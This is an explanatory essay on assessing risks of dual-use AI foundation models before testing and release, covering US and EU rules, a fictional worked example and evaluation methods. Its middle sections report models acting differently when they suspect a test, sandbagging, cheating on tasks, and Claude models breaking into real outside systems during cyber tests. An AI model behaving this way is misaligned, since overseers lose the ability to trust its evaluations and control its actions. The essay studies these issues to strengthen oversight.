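# Assessing the risks of dual-use AI foundation models before testing and before release

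## What is assessed, and the basic terms of risk

A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that is useful for ordinary work but could also seriously endanger security, public health or safety. For example, a model that can find software flaws can help a bank fix them or a thief exploit them, and a model that can answer advanced virology questions can help people develop vaccines or weapons. Because the same ability serves both purposes, a developer can rarely remove the danger without losing some of the usefulness.

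A risk assessment is a reasoned estimate of which harms could follow from a decision, how likely they are and how severe. The decision to begin testing a dual-use foundation model needs such an assessment, and so does the decision to release it. The first decision needs one because a model that can act on its own can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices for cases in which a system, during training or evaluation, does something that nobody intended or authorised.

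### The US definition and what became of it

The term comes from US policy. Its definition is in section 3(k) of the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A model had to meet every part of it:

- Its training data were broad, and the training generally used self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels.
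- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It was very good, or "could be easily modified" to become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control by deception or concealment.

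Under the order's wording about easy modification, a model that looks harmless when its training ends still counts if a little further training would make it dangerous. Safeguards don't affect the classification either, so a model that refuses every harmful request can still be a dual-use foundation model. The term therefore describes a source of danger without accounting for the protections around it. An assessment has to determine whether those protections are good enough.

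The parameter count is the weakest part of the order's definition. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without a minimum size, and that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities. Size is also a poor guide to danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the order's definition but acknowledges that parameters, data and computing power have only an uncertain relationship to what a model can do, and that many smaller, specialised models can also be misused. An assessor can therefore drop the minimum parameter count and keep the rest of the definition with little loss.

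President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Five days earlier, the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, had released the second public draft of its guidelines, numbered AI 800-1. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments until 15 March 2025. No final version seems to have followed. The document was still on NIST's list of current drafts on 2 March 2026, and NIST's news list for the responsible centre showed no finished version in early December 2026. The guidelines are voluntary, and anyone who cites them should cite them as a draft.

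The names around the draft have also changed, which can confuse readers of official documents. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its recent papers use "SI", for super intelligence, where older ones used "AI". One of them is a newer draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user.

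Current US policy uses the term "covered frontier model", from an executive order of June 2026. The term is little help to an outside assessor because the order does not define it, the threshold is classified, and the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for its lack of outside validation. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The 2023 wording, though revoked, remains the more usable public description.

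### The European term

EU law has a related category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains in a set of questions and answers last updated in July 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A model is currently presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations).

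The two categories overlap but are not the same. The US test depends on how well a model performs particular dangerous tasks, while the European test depends on how the model compares with the best available and how far it reaches into the market. A mid-sized model tuned to break into networks could be dual-use under the US test and still fall well short of the European computing threshold. A model's standing relative to the best models also changes as those models improve, but a model good enough to help make a nerve agent is no less dangerous after a better one comes out.

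The European term "systemic risk" refers to risks from the capabilities of a single model. The term can mislead, because in banking it usually means the risk that one failure will set off others. Failures that spread among connected systems therefore need a separate name.

### Hazard, exposure and the rest

Suppose a family wants to dig a swimming pool in the garden. The **hazard** is the source of possible harm, in this case deep water. **Exposure** is who or what the hazard can reach and how often, such as three small children who play in the garden twice a week. If nobody ever visited the garden, the hazard would be the same but there would be no exposure. **Likelihood** is the chance that a given harm happens within a given time, such as the chance that a child falls in unwatched during one summer. **Severity** is how bad the harm would be, from a fright to a death.

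The AI Safety Institute's draft takes its definition of risk from NIST's general framework for AI risk, which defines it as a composite of the probability of a harm and its magnitude. It is wise to consider both figures and not only their product, because a scraped knee every week and a drowning once a century might score the same on some scale, though no parent would treat them as equal.

A **safeguard** is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. For example, a fence around a swimming pool makes a child less likely to fall in, and a parent who knows how to resuscitate a child can reduce the harm if one does.

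**Marginal risk** is the risk that something adds to what exists without it. Suppose a neighbour's open pond already brings a 2 in 1,000 chance each summer that a child on the street drowns, and an unfenced pool would raise that chance to 5 in 1,000. The pool's marginal risk is then 3 in 1,000. **Residual risk** is the risk left after safeguards are counted. If a fence around the pool lowers the street's total to 3 in 1,000, the pool's residual risk is 1 in 1,000, since the pond still accounts for the other 2. The family should weigh this residual risk against a summer of swimming.

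It is easy to get this sum wrong. Someone who blames the pool for all 5 in 1,000 overstates its risk by including the pond's, and someone who credits the fence before any child has tried to climb it may understate the risk. Over time, if every family on the street compares its own pool with the pools already there, each new one may look like a small addition while the total keeps climbing. AI developers could make the same mistake, because the draft's recommended baseline is what malicious people can already do with existing tools, including earlier models.

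The pool example applies to AI in most respects. The draft's glossary doesn't define hazard or exposure, but the draft uses both ideas. Under the draft, developers should consider how many people a release would give access to, and how deep that access would go. The draft also states that misuse risk depends on the motives and resources of malicious people, the products that companies build on the model, and the defences society already has, as well as on the model itself.

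Unlike children kept out by a fence, attackers study the safeguards meant to stop them. According to the draft, a model that has learned to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Attackers may also have more time, money and knowledge than the people who tested the safeguards. The draft therefore includes a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk a developer measures beforehand and the risk the model may pose in use. It recommends a larger buffer when the harm is more serious or the estimate less certain.

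The AI 800-1 draft covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, so an assessment that followed it alone would have a large gap. NIST, NSA and CISA, by contrast, are concerned with systems that take significant actions without being instructed to. An assessor has to consider both kinds of risk.

### Assessing what has not happened yet

A prospective assessment is one that people make before the decision it concerns, about events that may never occur. An assessor who works before testing has no measurements of the model, and must reason from similar models already in use, from forecasts and from expert judgment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute places the first estimate of harm even earlier, before the developer has built the model. Estimates made this early will be rough, and a developer should expect to revise them, but the plan is easier to change at this stage than when later, better estimates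 are available.

A first-order effect follows directly from what a model does or helps someone do, as when a criminal steals patient records by using a flaw that the model found. A second-order effect arises from how people, markets or other systems respond to the first-order effect. If hospitals react to the theft by disconnecting their shared records, and doctors then miss a dangerous allergy, the missed allergy is a second-order effect.

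Compounding risk arises when connected systems pose more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. Two AI agents might each be tolerably safe alone but cause serious damage if one acts on the other's mistakes without checking. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation urged AISI to address multi-agent systems, where misuse can cascade through networks.

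### An invented case: Pellworth and Auger

Pellworth is a fictional software company, and Auger is its fictional model. All the numbers about them are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and none is evidence about any real product.

Pellworth has just trained Auger, a general-purpose model that writes and reviews code. Its engineers expect it to be very good at finding software flaws, but they have not tested it yet. The company plans to sell it through an online interface and as an agent. Customers using the interface would send in code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. NIST, NSA and CISA define an agent as something that can interact with an environment, take in information and carry out actions by itself in pursuit of a goal, typically through software that equips a model with tools. Pellworth's agent would log in to a customer's systems, search for flaws,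 write repairs and install them, without a person approving each step. All copies of the agent would run on Pellworth's servers and receive their updates from one place.

Before either product goes on sale, 40 employees would use Auger inside the company. This internal use brings its own exposure.

| What Pellworth knows or expects | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by Pellworth's previous model, out of 100 planted in test programs | 30 | Measured |
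| Flaws found by the best freely available model, same test | 40 | Measured |
| Flaws Auger will find, same test | 55 to 75 | Forecast |
| Employees with access during internal use | 40 | Plan |
| Customers of the online interface in the first year | 2,000 | Forecast |
| Customers of the agent in the first year | 200 | Forecast |
| Agent customers that run critical infrastructure, such as water companies and hospitals | 30 | Forecast |

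The two products carry different hazards. With the online interface, the main worry is a customer who submits someone else's code and uses the flaws Auger finds to attack. Exposure is wide, but Auger itself has no access to anything outside Pellworth. The agent would have a tenth as many customers but far deeper access to each of them. It could do harm without anyone intending it, for instance by installing a faulty repair on the computers that control a water pump. Because all copies get their updates from one source, the same fault could reach many customers in a single afternoon.

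As safeguards, Pellworth would check customers' identities, train Auger to refuse requests to attack systems the user does not own, and log the agent's actions. Nobody has tried to get around these safeguards yet, so the company has no basis for lowering its risk estimate much because of them.

A rough marginal comparison is already possible. An attacker who cannot get Auger can download the free model, which finds 40 of the 100 planted flaws, so Auger's expected advantage is 15 to 35 flaws. The free model is the right baseline, even if Pellworth's engineers naturally measure progress against their previous model, which scored 30. The advantage is only a difference in ability. The harm it would add depends on who gains access, which systems they attack, and whether the owners of those systems fix the flaws first.

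## How a risk assessment differs from a model evaluation

Suppose Pellworth now tests Auger, and the model finds 65 of the 100 planted flaws, which is in the middle of the forecast range. The company has learned something about Auger's ability, but it still doesn't know whether it should sell the model.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. A risk assessment uses these results as one of several inputs.

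| | Model evaluation | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can the model do, or tend to do, under these conditions? | Which harms could follow from this decision, how likely are they and how severe? |
| Object studied | The model, with the prompts and tools that testers give it | The model together with its users, its safeguards and the systems around it |
| Unit of result | A score or rate, such as 65 flaws found out of 100 | A likelihood and a severity, such as a 1 in 50 chance each year of cutting off water to 10,000 homes |
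| Time horizon | The days of the test | The months or years for which the decision stands |
| Parties considered | The testers, and sometimes volunteers who use the model | Users, attackers, and outsiders who never chose to use the model |
| Decision served | Whether the model has reached a set level of ability, and what to test next | Whether to go ahead, for whom and with which safeguards |

The word "evaluation" can be confusing because it has one meaning in risk management and another in AI testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, following international standards that predate today's AI. In those standards, "risk evaluation" is the stage at which an organisation decides whether a risk is acceptable. A model evaluation is a test that supplies information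 for the earlier analysis stage. When a developer writes that its evaluations are complete, readers should check whether it has judged the risk or only run the tests.

A test score doesn't measure how likely or how severe a harm is, and it can be unclear what ability it does measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind capability tests, argues that they treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. A question on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may call on memory, language skill and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. Auger's score of 65 has a similar weakness, because the test contains only the kinds of flaw that Pellworth's engineers thought to plant.

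An evaluation's findings can also become incomplete because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a system may acquire new tools or responsibilities afterwards. If Pellworth connected its agent to customers' billing systems six months after release, Auger would still find 65 flaws out of 100, but it could do a new kind of damage.

### One score under three kinds of access

To see how little the score settles, keep Auger's 65 fixed and vary only who can use the model. Assume that one person in 1,000 with access would like to break into someone else's systems, and that Pellworth's identity checks and refusals stop nine in ten of those who try it through the public interface. Assume also that 50,000 people would download Auger if Pellworth published its weights, the file of trained parameters that lets anyone run the model on their own machines. (Pellworth has no plan to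 do so.)

| Access | People with access | Expected would-be attackers | Expected number not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Public, with safeguards | 2,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Downloadable weights | 50,000 | 50 | 50 |

An expected 0.04 attackers means roughly a 1 in 25 chance that the staff include one. Downloadable weights would bring 250 times as many unstopped attackers as the guarded public service. The estimate for downloadable weights isn't reduced for safeguards, because people who hold the weights can skip Pellworth's identity checks and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Pellworth also could not recall the file from 50,000 computers the way it could close a customer's account.

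Counting attackers still doesn't measure harm, because an attack adds to the risk only if it needs a flaw that the free model would have missed. Publishing Auger would also raise the baseline for the next developer from 40 flaws to 65.

Staff-only access looks nearly harmless in the table partly because the table leaves out accidents. Pellworth's employees might run Auger without its refusals and with access to the servers that send updates to every copy of the agent. A mistake in that setting could do more harm than anything a customer does through the online interface. A thief who copied the weights from those servers would have everything a published download offers.

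Developers already make this distinction. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Since the underlying ability is the same, any difference in risk has to come from the safeguards and the users.

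In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from European law. They argue that an evaluation gives a regulator meaningful information about risk only if it accounts for access conditions and the path from the model to the harm. Where no earlier risk estimate exists, they suggest using open availability, connections to other systems and the number of potential users as early indicators. Pellworth could record all of these before running any tests.

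### What a laboratory trial found

Written tests had given people good reason to worry about biology. Models were outperforming experts on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. These results seem to suggest that such a model could coach a beginner through dangerous laboratory work.

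Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, checked that conclusion in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the other had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

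The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit. In a companion survey, subject experts had predicted 27% and practised forecasters had predicted 12%.

The more detailed results were more favorable to the models. In cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, though the data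 are also consistent with no benefit.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the models' high test scores translated into little benefit in the trial because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Safety filters can't explain the weak result, because the models in the trial ran without them.

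The trial does not prove that AI gives beginners no dangerous help, because so few participants finished the core tasks that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the newer model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Assessors can therefore no longer rely on the trial's effect size. The more lasting finding is the gap between answering questions and getting work done, and anyone who bases a risk estimate on written tests should explain how they have allowed for it.

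### Models that notice the test

The participants in Hong's trial knew they were in an experiment, and people often behave better when someone is watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models, too, increasingly recognize the tests that companies and governments partly rely on for major release decisions, and behave differently in them than they would in use.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese-language news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The institute's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening.

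The 96% figure is striking but easy to overread. A model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on as before. What an assessor needs to know is how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is thinner:

- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo. When researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it engaged in more covert behaviour, and when they introduced the thought that this was a test, it engaged in less. The awareness itself therefore made the model look safer.
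- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 the change was only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and the post calls its findings very tentative.
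- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the company's reviewers connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

The 96% and the 43% measure different things, since one concerns a passing thought and the other a thought that shaped a choice. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measured. Even figures for the same kind of awareness may not be comparable. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models tell tests from real use and found that the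 ranking could change depending on which model had produced the real-use examples.

Behavioural tests still have value, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. If a model behaves well while suspecting a test, the suspicion may be the reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the idea that nothing around it is real.

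Tests can also miss a problem because nobody thought to test the situation that reveals it. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has since added one but expects other gaps remain, and it calls building representative tests of this kind an open research problem.

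The episode also shows that an assessment can change for reasons that have little to do with a model's scores. In the system card for its next model, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### When a test finds nothing

A model's failure on a test of a dangerous ability is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though developers will often want to cite it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The framework separates competence, having the capability, from performance, showing it on a given occasion. A test measures performance, so a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers used a poor prompt, withheld a tool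 or stopped too early.

Chance also affects what an evaluation finds. Suppose Auger has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain type of server on each attempt, and Pellworth's testers try 50 times. The probability that they see no success is 0.99^50, or about 60%. An attacker who let the model try 1,000 times would expect to get in about ten times.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but as of January 2026 it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because sandbagging is meant to look like inability. Some developers now check for it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites a 24-hour review that Anthropic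 carried out before letting its own staff use Claude Mythos Preview. The review included a search for sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities.

Mougan and colleagues argue that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. Their example is HonestCyberEval, a test that gives the model the sections of code that contain the planted flaws. A model that can't exploit a flaw with that much help probably won't find and exploit one in a large, messy codebase. Success on such an easy test is only weak evidence of danger. They recommend starting with cheap, easy tests and moving to more realistic ones if the model passes or the result is unclear.

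Pellworth could follow this advice, provided it has reason to think Auger performed as well as it could. If Auger failed only a hard, realistic test, the company would have learned much less, and it should record the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed alongside the result.

### How safe is safe enough?

Even with perfect tests, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have been making this decision themselves, using looser standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet.

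Khlaaf and West use the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, as their example of how to assess risk properly. Starr distinguished risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, about the level of everyday risk that people normally accept. He proposed a design target at least a thousand times stricter. (The passage that Khlaaf and West quote gives this target both as 1 in 100 million and as a figure equal to 1 in 10 million.) Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave the choice of threshold to the public's representatives.

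Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has gone through this process for AI. Without an agreed threshold, a claim that a model is safe has no fixed meaning. They accuse developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but redefining them so much that the claims can't be verified. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They think foundation models used in defence or other safety-critical work should meet the same assurance requirements as any other component.

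Anthropic's system card gives the complaint some support. Its upper threshold for chemical and biological risk is whether a model can functionally replace rare experts. This threshold describes an ability and includes no figure for deaths or the chance of an attack. It is also impossible to tell whether "low" is stricter than Starr's 1 in 10,000.

The argument is strongest for a product like Pellworth's agent. A water company that demands a known failure rate from a pump controller can reasonably demand one from the software that rewrites the controller's code. The argument is weaker for misuse, because the harm depends on what criminals choose to do and no bench test can establish a failure rate. Khlaaf and West's account of the developers' motives, which centres on a supposed arms race with China, is more open to dispute, but their point about thresholds doesn't depend on it.

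Defenders of ability testing can reasonably reply that a measured ability is the firmest evidence available, because another team can repeat the test and get a similar answer. Nobody can check an estimate that a model has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an outage in this way. Wider assessments rest on judgement, which can be badly wrong, as the forecasts for Hong's trial were. On this view, an assessor who goes far beyond the test results gives up solid knowledge for guesses that only look precise.

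Test scores are firmer evidence than judgements about risk, but developers can't avoid judgement by relying on scores alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major system card, thinks that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that most of these decisions turn out well, and agrees that the new model fell short of the higher biology threshold. He doubts, however, that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Mougan and colleagues accept that even choosing which test to require involves a value judgement.

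If Pellworth released Auger because its score of 65 was below a limit of 70, it would be relying on unwritten assumptions about attackers, safeguards and repair times. If it wrote them down, a critic who knew that water companies take months to install repairs could correct the assumed repair time and keep the rest of the estimate, though writing the assumptions down would not in itself make them more accurate.

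## When to assess, and what the rules require

Pellworth could write down its assumptions about Auger before training the model, just before launching it, or at several times in between. An assessment point is a stage in a model's life cycle when the developer must finish a risk assessment before continuing work. There is no official list of these points. In its response to the AI Safety Institute's first draft of AI 800-1, the think tank IAPS urged the institute to reorganise its guidelines around the model life cycle, from an assessment before training to an analysis after any incident. Following a model through its life cycle in this way gives six assessment points.

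### Six assessment points

**Before training**, a developer knows what it wants to build, how much data and computing power it will use, and how its earlier models turned out, but it can only forecast what the new model will be able to do. Almost everything is still easy to change, including the training data and the decision to build the model.

**Before testing**, the model exists but nobody has measured it properly. Changing what it has learned means more training or starting again, but the test is still easy to change. Pellworth's testers could remove a tool, disconnect the test machines from the internet, or run one copy of Auger instead of the planned 50.

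**Before internal use**, the developer has test scores and perhaps some odd behaviour to explain. It can easily limit which employees get the model and which company systems it can reach. Delay reduces productivity somewhat, but no customer has planned around the model yet. Developers may still be in a hurry, as the 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview suggests.

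**Before release to selected partners**, the developer also has a record of how the model behaved in its employees' daily work. The developer can easily change the list of partners and each partner's permissions. Pellworth could give the agent to five software firms first and leave the water companies and hospitals until later. If something went wrong, it would only have to contact those five firms to withdraw the agent.

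**Before public release**, the developer knows as much as it can learn without exposing the public. By then, delay is expensive because the company has announced a date and signed contracts. It can still switch off individual features or restrict who can buy them. If it plans to publish the weights, this is its last chance to change anything, because it can't recall them afterward.

**After a major change**, such as further training, a new tool or a new type of customer, the developer can draw on evidence from real use, including how often its safeguards failed. It can still change software settings easily, but customers may now depend on the product. For example, if a water company had dismissed the engineers who used to install repairs by hand, Pellworth could no longer switch off the agent without creating a new danger.

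### Collingridge's dilemma

Developers learn more about a model at each later stage but find it harder to act on what they learn. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and is slow and expensive to change. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

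Collingridge thought that people's predictions would often be wrong. He therefore recommended preferring decisions whose errors are easy to detect and correct, rather than trying harder to predict the future.

Some invented figures show how this advice could work for Pellworth. Suppose that before training Auger, the company had thought there was a 30% chance that the finished model would be too good at attacking other people's systems, so that Pellworth would have to remove some of this ability. It had three options:

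| Option before training | Cost now | Cost later, if the ability has to go | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave examples of attacks out of the training data | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| Include them and hope for the best | None | $10 million | $3 million |
| Include them only in the last stage of training, and save a copy of the model from before that stage | $0.5 million | $4 million | $1.7 million |

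The first option costs $2 million because Auger would also be worse at repairing flaws, and Pellworth would lose sales. It is still cheaper on average than hoping for the best if the chance of trouble is above 20% ($2 million divided by $10 million). The third option, the kind Collingridge favoured, is the cheapest of the three for any chance between about 8% and 37%, so Pellworth doesn't need an accurate forecast to choose it. The table counts only the company's own costs. Any harm to outsiders before Pellworth noticed the problem would be a further reason to act early.

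Testing partly resolves the dilemma because it reveals some of a model's effects before the public depends on the model. Tests can do harm, so the assessment before testing is one of the more valuable of the six, though also one of the hardest to do well.

Governments face the dilemma too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late can expose society to serious risks. It presents California's law as a way to ease the problem, because the law makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules.

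### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's binding obligations come from the AI Act, and those for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but that regulators presume a company following it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance in another way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the detailed provisions on risk.

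California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

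Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Cooley finds that the amended act closely follows California's in many respects, with additions on matters such as incidents, ownership and penalties. Illinois has a similar law, most of which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

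Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is in force, but its review of new models is voluntary for companies.

| Assessment point | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No fixed assessment | None | None | None |
| Before testing | No fixed assessment; the company chooses when to run lighter tests | None | None | None |
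| Before internal use | Risk must be acceptable, but no full assessment is due | Large developers must publish how they review risks before extensive use, and send summaries to the state | Largely as in California | None |
| Before release to selected partners | Full assessment, if this places the model on the EU market | Public report, unless the partners are mainly developing or evaluating the model | Largely as in California | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
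| Before public release | Full assessment | Public report, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | Public report | No separate step |
| After a major change | Full assessment before the changed model goes on the market | New report if the change is substantial | Largely as in California | No provision |

None of the four explicitly requires a risk assessment before testing. The AI Safety Institute's guidelines cover the period before a model exists, but they are voluntary and still in draft.

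The EU Code comes closest to requiring a risk assessment before testing. Its signatories assess risk throughout a model's life and run light tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves, based, for example, on the amount of computing used in training or the tools the model can use. They also promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. A strict reader could argue that testing is part of development, so a company must judge the risk before testing starts. But the Code doesn't require a full assessment until the model is about to go on the market, and the trigger points lead to more tests, which is of little help if testing itself is dangerous.

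The Code also requires the company to confirm its general framework, the document that explains how it will judge risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. CSET points out that a company that fixes its levels of acceptable risk in advance can't loosen them just before a launch. Pellworth could do the same by choosing its limit for Auger before anyone sees a test score.

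California's law has the clearest provisions on internal use. A large developer's published framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may never see them. The law doesn't define "extensively", and a company could reasonably say that a week of tests by six engineers isn't extensive use.

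A model can fall under one of these rules but not another. Suppose Pellworth used 5 × 10^25 operations to train Auger. If it sold Auger in Europe, the AI Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk. In California, Auger would not count as a frontier model, even though it would be just as capable of finding software flaws there.

### How the US order works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the full text of the order, lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. Officials decide partly by using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical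 infrastructure, to get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and public release may come much later. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the period only as up to 30 days before release, without this distinction. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer that allowed two days of access would still be within the order's terms. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model could have alarming abilities in biology and still fall outside the order.

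The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Officials can look at a model and voice concerns, but the procedure doesn't let them stop its release.

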